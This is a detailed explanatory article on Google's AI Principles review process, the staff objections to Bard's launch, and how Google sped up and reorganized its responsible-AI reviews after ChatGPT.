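# Google's AI review process, staff objections to Bard and the responsible-AI reorganizations of 2023–2024

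## Google's AI Principles and the teams responsible for them before ChatGPT

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on March 21, 2023. Earlier that month, two Google reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their assessment, according to two unnamed people in a New York Times report that also ran in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed with an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the assessment.

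The reviewers worked from the AI Principles, a set of rules Google had published in 2018 in response to a dispute over a military contract. They belonged to one of several Google groups with similar names but different powers. A dispute over research on language models, the technology behind Bard, later reshaped some of these groups.

### Project Maven and the 2018 rules

In September 2017 Google signed a contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyze drone footage for a Pentagon program called Project Maven. By early April 2018 more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The letter, which eWeek quoted, asked Google to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology. The signatures later passed 4,000 and at least a dozen employees resigned, according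 to the Bloomberg report in Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million deal, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, The Intercept (2018) reported.

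Pichai published the AI Principles on June 7, six days after Greene's announcement. 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) traced the work on them to the staff backlash. However, Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the first work on an ethical charter to 2017, and Google's biography of Gennai, *Jen Gennai*, states that she co-authored the Principles that year. The two accounts are compatible, since a charter was probably under way before the protest, and the protest explains why it came out when it did and why it dealt with weapons.

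Google undertook to assess its AI applications against seven objectives. They should:

1. be socially beneficial, with likely benefits that "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides";
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias;
3. be built and tested for safety, in appropriate cases with trials in constrained environments and monitoring after release;
4. be accountable to people, through feedback, explanations and appeal;
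5. incorporate privacy design principles, such as notice and consent;
6. meet rigorous scientific standards;
7. be offered for uses that fit the other six objectives.

Google also named four kinds of application it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google could still do other military work, including cybersecurity, training and recruitment, so the staff who signed the Maven letter got only part of what they asked for.

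The first of the four bans allowed Google to proceed with an application that carried a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice would therefore not be barred automatically, and Google would have to weigh its harms against its benefits. Accuracy is part of the first objective, in which Google promises to "strive to make high-quality and accurate information readily available," and has no objective of its own. Pichai called the Principles "concrete standards," but six months later Google described them as "intentionally high-level," to leave room for changing circumstances. What the Principles required of a particular product depended a good deal on who applied them.

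Google removed the four bans when it rewrote the Principles in February 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A year later, it went ahead with a new Pentagon deal despite strong employee opposition, according to Fortune (2026).

### Why chatbots state falsehoods fluently

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text which words tend to follow others. A chatbot uses such a model to reply to messages that a person types. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post with which Google opened Bard, called the model a "prediction engine." It builds a response one word at a time from the words likely to come next, but doesn't always choose the most probable one, because that would make its answers uncreative. In one mistake included in the post, Bard was asked for easy indoor plants and gave the scientific name of the ZZ plant as *Zamioculcas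 zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. The wrong name looks like a botanical name, and the model predicts likely words without checking them against a reference book.

Researchers call such errors hallucinations. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They trace the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate its training text. A model that produced only true sentences could also be used to tell true sentences from false ones, because it would give the true ones a high probability and the false ones a low probability. A model can learn to recognize correct spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot tell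 it from the 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice its error rate at telling true sentences from false ones, even if every sentence it learned from was true. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Developers then tune the model in a second stage, which they could use to teach the model to admit ignorance. Most tests of language models discourage this by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess can only help. Training on human ratings also teaches a model to sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

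How far developers can eliminate these errors is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs with evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Both findings can be true if errors can become much rarer without disappearing. Google's managers knew of the problem before Bard came out. Elizabeth Reid, the company's vice president of search, compared these models to a child who feels obliged to answer and so makes up something plausible. She said Google was training its models to say they don't know instead. Her remarks are in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from the weeks before Bard's release.

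### Meena, the chatbot Google held back

Google had a capable chatbot three years before Bard. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues presented Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). The model had 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and was trained on 40 billion words from public social media conversations. Paid raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best rival chatbot.

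This measure's second question was meant to penalize vagueness, but it penalized honest admissions of ignorance just as much, which bears on the problem of made-up answers. As a check, the team scored a dummy bot that answered every question with "I don't know." Raters found most of its replies sensible but none of them specific, so it scored 35%. Raters were supposed to mark factual errors as not making sense, but only by their own common sense, and the team left factuality as a separate quality for later work.

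Google did not let the public try Meena. In the company's announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that there would be no external demo for now because of the challenges of safety and bias. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said in The Wall Street Journal's account, carried by Fox Business, that the team wanted at least a limited release but Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness. Three people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times, in a report carried by Communications Today, that Google had deemed it too risky. This is better evidence than most of what is known about Google's internal decisions, because Nemade spoke under his own name and a Google spokesman confirmed that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the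 company had barred wider releases "for various reasons." Those reasons may not all have concerned ethics, since current and former employees also told the Journal that executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising business.

The team kept developing the system with more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Two of its main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google in late 2021, frustrated that they could not release it to the public. Bard ran on a lighter version of LaMDA when it launched.

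### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI research team. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues submitted a conference paper on the risks of large language models, including racial bias, and Google asked her to withdraw it. Both sides agree on this, Fortune (2020) reported, but they disagree about how she left. On December 2 Gebru announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). She said her managers had ended her employment over a message to colleagues, which they called "inconsistent with the duties of a manager." Jeff Dean, who led AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that Google had accepted. The company also said the paper lacked rigor.

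Mitchell publicly criticized Google's handling of the affair. The company locked her out of its network in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. In a statement to Axios, reported in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused her of several violations of its conduct and security rules, including taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. The New York Times described the conduct more mildly, as saving some work emails to a personal Google Drive account.

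The day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google put its research on responsible AI under a single executive, Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, described this as an attempt to stabilize the groups after the upheaval. Croak told Hejazi Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*, that the field was polarized and that she wanted its arguments to become more diplomatic. Gebru said her "biggest disappointment" was that Croak was "legitimizing this" (Taipei Times, 2021).

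In May 2021 Croak announced that her team would double to 200 researchers and that Pichai had promised it a larger operating budget (Mickle, 2021, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*). She gave no timeline. A year later, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that former team members had seen little progress. Google's own figures do not show whether the team reached 200. The company's update for 2021 described it as "growing to 200 experts," and in March 2022 *Lift as you lead*, a post by Jana (2022) on Google's blog, put Croak's researchers and Gennai's reviewers together at more than 200 people. The pledge concerned Croak's researchers and would not by itself have given Gennai more reviewers.

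More than a dozen current and former employees later told Bloomberg that the loss of Gebru and Mitchell was a significant turning point (republished in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023). Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher who later worked at Gebru's new institute, described the period as "a scary time" for people whose job was to say a product was not ready.

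### Who could decide what at the end of 2022

Gennai's Responsible Innovation team handled product reviews. She founded it in 2018 with about half a dozen full-time staff, and it included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers. By the end of 2022 it was part of Google's compliance office. Its reviewers gave what Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) calls "launch guidance," which could be an approval, an approval with recommendations or a call for more thorough rework. Google's description does not make clear whether product teams had to follow this guidance. Gennai's work came under Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer and president of global affairs. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations lists responsible innovation and content trust and safety among his responsibilities.

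Croak's Responsible AI research teams belonged to Google Research. They studied fairness, transparency and similar questions, built tools for testing models, and measured how far product teams had adopted recommended practices. Their role was advisory, and they did not decide whether products could launch. Outsiders easily confuse these teams with Gennai's group because Google presented the two side by side and journalists called both its AI ethics team. Gebru and Mitchell had worked on the research side, while the reviewers who objected to Bard worked for Gennai.

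Trust and Safety was older and dealt with abuse of Google's products and breaches of its content policies. Its specialists worked within product teams. Google counted these teams as the first of three tiers in applying the Principles, below the reviewers. Gennai had led user research in Trust and Safety before 2018. Laurie Richardson signed a Google responsibility report (2024) as the division's vice president, but it is unclear who ran the division at the end of 2022.

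DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google had bought, was then still separate from Google Research and was led by its co-founder Demis Hassabis. Meena came from Google Research's Brain team. DeepMind does not appear in Google's 2021 chart of the bodies that applied the Principles.

The Advanced Technology Review Council was at the top of that chart. It was a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives, and Google named no permanent head for it. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced a separate, outside council with a similar name in March 2019, and Google announced its end nine days later. The review council took the hardest cases, set policy across products and could hold a product back. In 2018 it backed a proposal from Google's cloud division not to sell general-purpose facial recognition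 until the company had worked through the policy questions. In 2021 it decided that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review, a condition that applied to Bard.

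## How an AI Principles review worked

Most of what the public knows about AI Principles reviews comes from Google, mainly from its reports for 2022 and 2023. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, lists four steps: intake, analysis, adjustment and decision. A former employee has described a far less orderly process.

### The request and the choice of reviewers

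A review usually began when a product or research team asked for one. In 2022 teams made requests through the Responsible Innovation team's internal website, which also had case studies and guidance. Beforehand, they could ask experts questions during office hours or ask for testing by ProFair, a group within Responsible Innovation that tried to provoke biased behavior from Google's products. Reviewers also looked through new research papers, product ideas and other projects, so they could notice a project without receiving a request. Google Cloud, the hardware division and the health teams had their own review bodies.

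Reviewers started by identifying which AI Principles applied to a project. According to Google, their expertise ranged from philosophy and law to design and engineering. They consulted other Google specialists in privacy, security and machine-learning fairness when needed.

The only detailed account of how requests reached reviewers comes from an unnamed former employee, whose claims Fox Business published in *Former Google employee* after Bard became Gemini. By this account, staff read submissions in a system called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, known as CHAOS, and assigned them to colleagues. CHAOS was a Google form rather than a ticketing system, so it sent no alerts, and a request assigned to someone out of the office could wait a long time. Reviewers had no deadline unless someone specified that a team was trying to launch the product. The former employee also said that many reviewers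 had no background in AI or technology, and that department heads could change who carried out a review. Google replied that these were "old claims that reflect a single former employee's view" and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

Google's reply did not address the form, the deadlines or the reviewers' training individually. The claim about training partly fits Google's own description, because a team that includes philosophers and lawyers will have members who have never built a language model. Google presented this mix of backgrounds as a strength. A lawyer can recognize a privacy problem without knowing how to train a model, but estimating how often a chatbot will give dangerous answers takes technical knowledge, or test results from someone who has it. The only source for the missing deadlines and alerts is one anonymous person.

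### The harms taxonomy

Reviewers then had to work out what could go wrong. Google gave them a harms taxonomy, a list of the ways an AI system can hurt people, grouped by type. It drew on published research and hundreds of analyses from earlier reviews, and Google hoped it would make reviews more consistent across the company.

A public taxonomy, to which Google linked in its report for 2023, gives an idea of the contents. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, collected 172 papers and frameworks, recorded how each one described harm, and grouped the descriptions. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google. They arrived at five types:

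- **Representational harms** reinforce demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a social group. In one example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of Black women.
- **Allocative harms** deprive people of opportunities or money, as when hiring software ranks men's résumés above women's.
- **Quality-of-service harms** arise when a product works worse for some groups, a known problem with face and speech recognition.
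- **Interpersonal harms** damage relations between people, for instance by making stalking or harassment easier.
- **Societal harms** affect whole communities and institutions, and include misinformation and damage to the environment.

The first three types concern unequal treatment of social groups, which the second AI Principle covers. A chatbot's false answers are harder to classify. Misinformation counts as a harm to society, but someone who gets hurt following a chatbot's wrong instructions is harmed more directly. Shelby and colleagues warned that any taxonomy can divert attention from harms outside it, and asked users of theirs to keep considering new ones.

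### How reviewers calculated risk

In 2022 the Responsible Innovation team adopted an updated risk assessment framework. In it Google defined risk as a function of "the magnitude of the harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency." As a formula:

risk = magnitude × likelihood × frequency

Reviewers used inherent risk, the risk that exists before any safeguards take effect, to decide which dangers to deal with first. The framework made an earlier practice more exact. Google reported in December 2018 that reviewers had weighed the scale, severity and likelihood of best and worst cases for each product.

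Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching. Google's example was a tool that helps medical specialists diagnose disease. It might raise concerns about fairness or privacy, but withholding it would leave patients without its help. This rule follows from the AI Principles, which allow a risky application if its benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a chatbot receives 50,000 questions a day about doses of medicine, that one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and that reviewers rate the harm of such an answer at 8 on a scale of 10. The inherent risk is 8 × 0.001 × 50,000, or 400 points a day. A filter that stops 90% of the dangerous answers reduces the risk to 40 points. Suppose that without the chatbot people would turn to worse sources, and that reviewers put the resulting harm at 100 points a day. Launching the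 chatbot would then do less harm than not launching it, but only with the filter.

This result depends on the estimate of one dangerous answer in 1,000, and reviewers cannot know the exact rate before the public uses the chatbot. If the true figure is one in 200, the risk with the filter is 200 points a day, and Google should have held the chatbot back. With a limited release, fewer people get hurt while the company finds out the true error rate, but the comparison doesn't change by itself. Admitting a tenth of the users cuts the harm from 200 points to 20 and the harm that the chatbot prevents from 100 to 10.

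Google's definition has no scale for magnitude and no threshold for unacceptable risk, although one purpose of the framework was to develop clearer standards of acceptable risk. Two reviewers could therefore apply the same formula to the same product and reach different conclusions.

The former employee who spoke to Fox Business claimed that the assessment changed more fundamentally after the team moved into Google's compliance office, shifting from how a model might affect users to what business risk it posed to Google. Google rejected this person's account as a whole. The claim is more plausible because the framework borrowed from the company's general system for managing business risks. However, Google's published description still gave priority to a product's effects on people and their environment, and its formula measures harm without mentioning cost to the company.

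### Mitigations and launch guidance

After identifying the risks, reviewers matched them to safeguards, which Google calls mitigations. They might ask a team to go through ProFair testing or to publish a model card or data card, which are short documents on how a model performs or where a dataset came from. Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* reported that ProFair consultations had doubled in a year and that reviews leading to such a card had risen by 68%.

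One research team had made a set of images with labels for people's apparent gender and age range so that developers could test their systems for bias. Reviewers weighed this benefit against the risk of attaching sensitive labels to people. According to Google's 2021 account, the reviewers required a data card explaining the limitations, and the company then released the dataset.

In 2022 reviewers were also testing a method for applying the ban on surveillance that violates international norms. They considered what a product was for, then who would use it, then safeguards such as mandatory face blurring. They used the method on Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks global land use in near real time, and concluded that its benefits to society outweighed the potential harm.

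The review ended in launch guidance. In its report for 2022, Google wrote that this guidance "may include" approval, approval with recommendations, or more thorough rework. In its post earlier the same year, Google had listed approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and "non-approval." The one-page summary also had reviewers decide "whether to pursue or not pursue" an application. Because Google wrote "may include," it probably did not intend the later list to be complete, and it announced no change in reviewers' powers. The power to refuse matters for Bard because Gennai later argued that reviewers should not say whether to proceed with an experiment.

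Google's reviewers had turned projects down. In the year before its 2021 post, they decided against publicly releasing models that create photorealistic faces, because people could use them to make deepfakes and spread misinformation. Google's report for 2021 also describes how a Google Cloud review committee rejected a product for judging creditworthiness in 2019, because a system built with the data and technology of the time could have disadvantaged people by race or gender. A second Cloud committee, in which four senior executives all had to agree, later rejected many custom projects of the same kind. Cloud then stopped developing them until it could reduce the risks.

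In most cases, reviewers approved a launch if the team applied their suggestions. The Advanced Technology Review Council had the final say on applications that might affect several product areas.

### The decision not to release Imagen

Google's fullest published account of a review concerns Imagen, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Its developers presented it in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) and did not release its code or a public demo.

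The reviewers' first concern was that people might use Imagen to make deepfakes, violent scenes, harmful stereotypes and pornography if they could freely generate pictures of human beings. Google therefore blocked all pictures of people in the first tests, even though only its own employees took part. As more employees tried Imagen, the block disappointed them, especially because other companies' models could generate people.

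To find a narrower rule, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial faces and tested whether Google's existing face-classification software could pick out the photorealistic ones. It worked well, so Google began to allow pictures of people, such as a cartoon of a surgeon, as long as they contained no photorealistic face. The rule reduced the danger of deepfakes but did little about stereotypes, which a cartoon can convey as well as a photograph.

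Google also sent in testers to look for flaws and built filters against sexual, hateful, violent and dangerous requests. It concluded that this work had reduced the risk without eliminating it, and kept Imagen from the public for several reasons:

- **Training data.** Imagen had learned partly from about 400 million images with captions from LAION, a public collection. An audit of a LAION dataset had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.
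- **Bias.** In small internal tests Imagen favored people with lighter skin and tended to portray occupations according to Western gender stereotypes. Bias also appeared in pictures of activities, events and objects.
- **Quality.** When raters compared Imagen's pictures with real ones for realism, they preferred Imagen's just over 39% of the time. The figure rose to nearly 44% when the team left out descriptions that mentioned people. At 50%, raters would have had no preference.
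- **Lack of tests.** Researchers had done much less work on measuring bias in image generators than in programs that label or describe images.

The case is good evidence that concerns about harm could keep a capable system inside Google, but weaker evidence that reviewers could stop a product that its developers wanted to release. Much of Google's explanation repeats the developers' paper almost word for word, and in it they present the decision as their own. They described their main aim as research and put products for ordinary users largely outside its scope. Reviewers and developers seem to have agreed, and nobody had a launch date to meet.

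Google later softened its position. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes weighing the risk of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators, who could use lifelike pictures of people in their work. Google agreed to make image generators available with strict testing and safeguards such as filters. In 2023 it also gave some cloud customers a tool for digitally watermarking Imagen's pictures so that others could identify them as artificial.

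### The eleven reviews of LaMDA

LaMDA, the model behind the first version of Bard, went through more reviews than Imagen is known to have had. Google counted eleven separate AI Principles reviews of LaMDA in its report for 2022. The launch of AI Test Kitchen, an online space where people outside Google could try experimental uses of LaMDA, required several reviews.

Google named three concerns about LaMDA: fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in a machine. The third had become public in 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient. After Google fired him, Fortune (2022) reported the company's statement that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns under the AI Principles and told him that the evidence did not support them.

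The same article, from July 2022, already gives the figure of eleven reviews. Either Google held no further AI Principles review of LaMDA in the second half of the year, or it repeated an old number in its annual report. The count is evidence of sustained attention to the model, but without dates or results it doesn't show how many of the reviews covered a public chatbot or whether any ended in a recommendation against a launch.

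The Advanced Technology Review Council reviewed LaMDA twice in 2022. Google did not make clear whether it counted these reviews among the eleven. The council decided to put careful development, testing and safeguards ahead of a quick launch. De Freitas and Shazeer had already pushed Google to give outside researchers access to their chatbot, tried to get it into the Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demo. Executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once citing the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to people quoted in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. The executives who could have overruled a cautious review of LaMDA were in no hurry to release it until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

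### Whether teams had to ask for a review

Google and its employees have described the obligation differently over the years.

| Date | Source | Who needed a review |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Google, blog post | Google encouraged any employee to apply for one |
| 2021 | Google, annual report | Every large language model, before launch |
| 2022 | Google, annual report | Google encouraged all employees to use the process |
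| April 2023 | Two employees, in Insurance Journal | Almost nobody, with some exceptions |
| End of 2023 | Google, annual report | Every generative AI project |

The two employees told Bloomberg, whose report Insurance Journal republished, that ethics reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary. They said the exceptions were research papers and Google Cloud, which reviewed its customer deals and upcoming products. Gennai's team also had to conduct a "sensitive topics" review of AI research in areas such as biometrics, identity features and children. Some employees sought advice from the ethics staff even when they did not have to.

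Google's wording up to the end of 2022 supports them. Google said it encouraged employees to use AI Principles reviews, while its Privacy Advisory Council, a separate body, reviewed all projects for privacy concerns. Google would have had little reason to describe the two so differently if both had been compulsory. In January 2023, Croak and Gennai (2023) wrote in *Responsible AI* that strong governance was needed to identify and reduce risks before a launch, but they did not claim that every product went through a review.

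Bloomberg's sources did not list the council's 2021 rule on large language models among the exceptions. Under that rule, Bard needed a full review even if the sources were right about most of Google's products, and it received one. It is less clear what counted as a full review. The former employee told Fox Business that teams working on generative AI or image search did not have to cooperate with the fairness specialists and could refuse reviewers' requests to test a product. If this is accurate, a compulsory review could go ahead without the tests that reviewers wanted, although Google disputes the former employee's description of its launches.

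By the end of 2023, Google said it conducted AI Principles reviews for "all generative AI projects." It held more than 500 reviews that year, more than twice as many as the year before, and most concerned putting generative AI models into products and features.

Google's statement does not necessarily contradict what the two employees had said in April, because they were talking about its products in general and the statement covers only generative AI. Both could have been true all along, but it is more likely that the requirement changed during 2023, although Google did not announce a change. The company reported that it was building its AI reviews into a wider pre-launch process that checked early designs against the AI Principles and existing and emerging laws. It said this was partly because the number of generative AI reviews was growing. The evidence fits best if Google required reviews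 for launches of large language models from 2021 and extended the requirement to other generative AI projects in 2023. Google is the only source for the claim that it missed none of these projects.

Google's counts of reviews are also hard to reconcile. If 500 was more than double the previous year's total, Google probably held around 250 reviews or fewer in 2022, which agrees with the "hundreds" in that year's report. Yet its 2022 post referred to thousands of reviews since 2019, and at 250 a year it would have held fewer than 1,000 by then. Either the earlier years were much busier, or Google was counting different things as reviews, perhaps including consultations or reviews of research papers. The rise to 500 shows that Google's recorded workload grew, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly reviewers examined each project.

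In its report for 2023, Google wrote that it released generative AI to the public only after teams had put the recommended or required mitigations in place. One example was Universal Dubbing, which translates the speech in a video and alters the speaker's lips to match. It could produce highly believable deepfakes, but research with the University of Arizona found that realistic dubbed videos helped non-native speakers learn English faster. Reviewers approved it for research and education under strict access controls, and Google later limited the expanded service to authorized partners.

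## How Google sped up its reviews after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within weeks Google's executives were pressing for faster reviews and preparing to accept more risk. Much of the evidence comes from a Google slide presentation that The New York Times described in January 2023. The Times later obtained access to a recording of Gennai talking to her staff. The presentation and the recording show what executives wanted more clearly than what reviewers then did.

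### The code red

In December 2022 someone in Google's management declared a "code red," telling staff to shift time and resources toward AI projects. The New York Times first attributed the declaration to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. "I did not issue a code red," he told the newspaper in a podcast interview at the end of March 2023, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*, though he granted that other people had probably sent emails announcing one. The Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) then attributed the declaration to "someone in management." Pichai did confirm in the same interview that he was encouraging teams to move urgently.

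Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their daily roles in 2019. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the Times that the founders returned for several meetings in December 2022 at Pichai's invitation, reviewed the company's AI strategy and approved plans to add more chatbot features to its search engine. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of Search with a chatbot. These plans would have given Gennai's reviewers more to examine even if the rules had stayed the same.

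Google announced Bard in February, and AI features for YouTube, Google Docs and health care followed within weeks. Employees told Bloomberg, in a report republished by Insurance Journal, that this pace left too little time to study potential harms. They also said that safety and ethics staff had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

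### Kent Walker's message to the review council

The Advanced Technology Review Council had chosen caution when it reviewed LaMDA earlier in 2022. It met again less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. According to the slides, its members, who included Walker and Jeff Dean, went over products Google hoped to present at its May conference, including a program for creating and editing images and a third version of AI Test Kitchen.

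The Times later reported on a meeting at which Walker told research and safety executives on the council that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. This may have been the same meeting, but the newspaper said only that it took place after ChatGPT's release. Gennai attended and later described it to her staff, in the recording that Communications Today quotes. She described it as "Kent talking at the A.T.R.C. execs" and telling them that AI was the company's priority. She recounted him saying, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She said he told them to fast-track AI projects, and some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. The report does not name these executives or specify the standards.

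The recording is strong evidence of what Gennai told her team, but weaker evidence of Walker's exact words, since she was recalling them. He may have been sincerely asking for concerns, although "let's get in line" sounds more like a request to settle objections quickly. Gennai's team had already documented that chatbots could produce false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them and help people carry out mass harassment online.

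Walker also oversaw Gennai's work, so the executive responsible for the reviewers was the one pressing the council that decided the hardest cases to move faster. A reviewer who wanted to stop a launch would have had to persuade council members who had just heard that launches were the priority. Gabriel told the Times that Google was using its AI Principles and internal governance structures to share its advances responsibly.

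### The Green Lane, self-review and "recalibrated" risk

According to the slides, Google had set up a fast track called the "Green Lane," under which it pushed the employees who checked technology for fairness and ethics to approve upcoming AI products more quickly. The company would also find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releasing the technology.

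The Green Lane affected how long reviews took, but the Times did not report which steps it shortened, which products qualified for it or how long reviews took before and after. Cutting the time requests spent in a queue, which the former employee said could be long, would not make reviews less thorough, but skipping bias testing or leaving reviewers no time to consult specialists would. The Times wrote that the consequences of the streamlined approach were not yet clear.

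It is also somewhat unclear when the fast track began. The Times wrote in January that Google had established it, but *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer that cited the Times, described it as a proposal. In March the Times again wrote that Google had established it, so it probably existed before Bard came out.

Under self-review, product teams would judge the risks of their own systems. They know those systems best, and if they handled simple cases, Gennai's staff would have more time for difficult ones. But a team that wants to launch has a reason to underestimate the risks. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot that answers medical questions, a team that underestimated the rate of dangerous answers by a factor of five would approve a product it should have held back, and no outsider would check the figure.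 The slides presented self-review as a plan, and Google had not replaced central review for its chatbot by March 2023, when two of Gennai's reviewers assessed Bard.

The recalibration concerned how much risk Google would accept. Google had published no threshold, so nobody outside the company could measure how far it moved, but the slides give some idea of the direction. For the planned demonstration of Search with a chatbot, Google prioritized getting facts right, ensuring safety and keeping out misinformation. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. One method was to block certain words, which stops a slur but not an insult in ordinary language. The Times article does not mention Bard, whose name Google had yet to announce, and it is unclear which standard the company applied to Bard.

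Google could have defended a higher tolerance for risk under its own framework, which required reviewers to count the harm of not launching. Before ChatGPT, Google could keep most people away from capable chatbots by withholding its own, but a delay protected them less once they could use OpenAI's. This argument works only if Google's chatbot was at least as safe as the alternative. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google's chatbot was safer. However, an analysis compiled by Google found that its tools were worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content, and less accurate than humans. The comparison relied on OpenAI's self-reported figures and tested the detection of harmful content, so it doesn't establish which chatbot gave more dangerous answers, but it does show that Google had no firm basis for assuming its own safeguards were better.

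The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks. Google proposed to filter copyrighted material out of answers and to stop its AI from sharing information that could identify people. All three risks could bring lawsuits or regulatory action against Google, which fits the former employee's claim that assessments had shifted toward risks to the business. But the slides were a planning document rather than a review, and executives discuss legal risks even at companies whose reviewers focus on users.

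Google kept working quickly on Bard after its launch. Managers told staff to work at "Bard speed," according to The Information, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. Legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day. People who had worked on the team said this startled some colleagues and invigorated others. The Information did not report how long AI Principles reviews took.

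### The release scores for fairness and child safety

Google scored its products in several categories to measure whether they were ready for the public, Bloomberg reported. In December 2022 Gennai called a meeting of the Responsible Innovation team and suggested some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Engineers would still have to reach 100% in categories such as child safety, but she said the company might not need 99% for fairness, its term for reducing bias. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she told her staff, and that could be enough for a launch.

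If the fairness score was a pass rate, the change was large. Suppose that testers send a chatbot 10,000 requests designed to provoke biased replies:

| Score | Replies that fail | Compared with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | – |
| 85% | 1,500 | 15 times as many |
| 80% | 2,000 | 20 times as many |

Although the score falls by less than a fifth, failures rise at least fifteenfold. In the reviewers' risk formula, the likelihood of a biased reply would rise by the same factor, so Google would have to admit only a fifteenth to a twentieth as many users to keep the total risk constant. A limited release could do that for a while, but each user would still get biased replies 15 to 20 times as often.

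The reports do not define the score. It may have been the share of checklist items completed, in which case a product at 80% would have a fifth of its fairness work left to do, and the danger would depend on which items remained. It could also have compared how well a product served different groups, so that 80% might mean speech recognition worked four-fifths as well for the worst-served group as for the best-served one. The 99% figure may not have been a formal requirement, since Gennai may have used it to mean near perfection. Her phrase "or something" suggests that she was estimating aloud, and Bloomberg did not report that Google adopted 80% or 85% as a rule.

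If the 100% requirement for child safety was a pass rate, meeting it also would not rule out failures. A product that passes all of 3,000 independent tests could still fail as often as about once in 1,000 uses, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million conversations a day, that would mean up to about 1,000 failures daily. How much a perfect score shows therefore depends heavily on how many tests a company runs and how closely they resemble real use.

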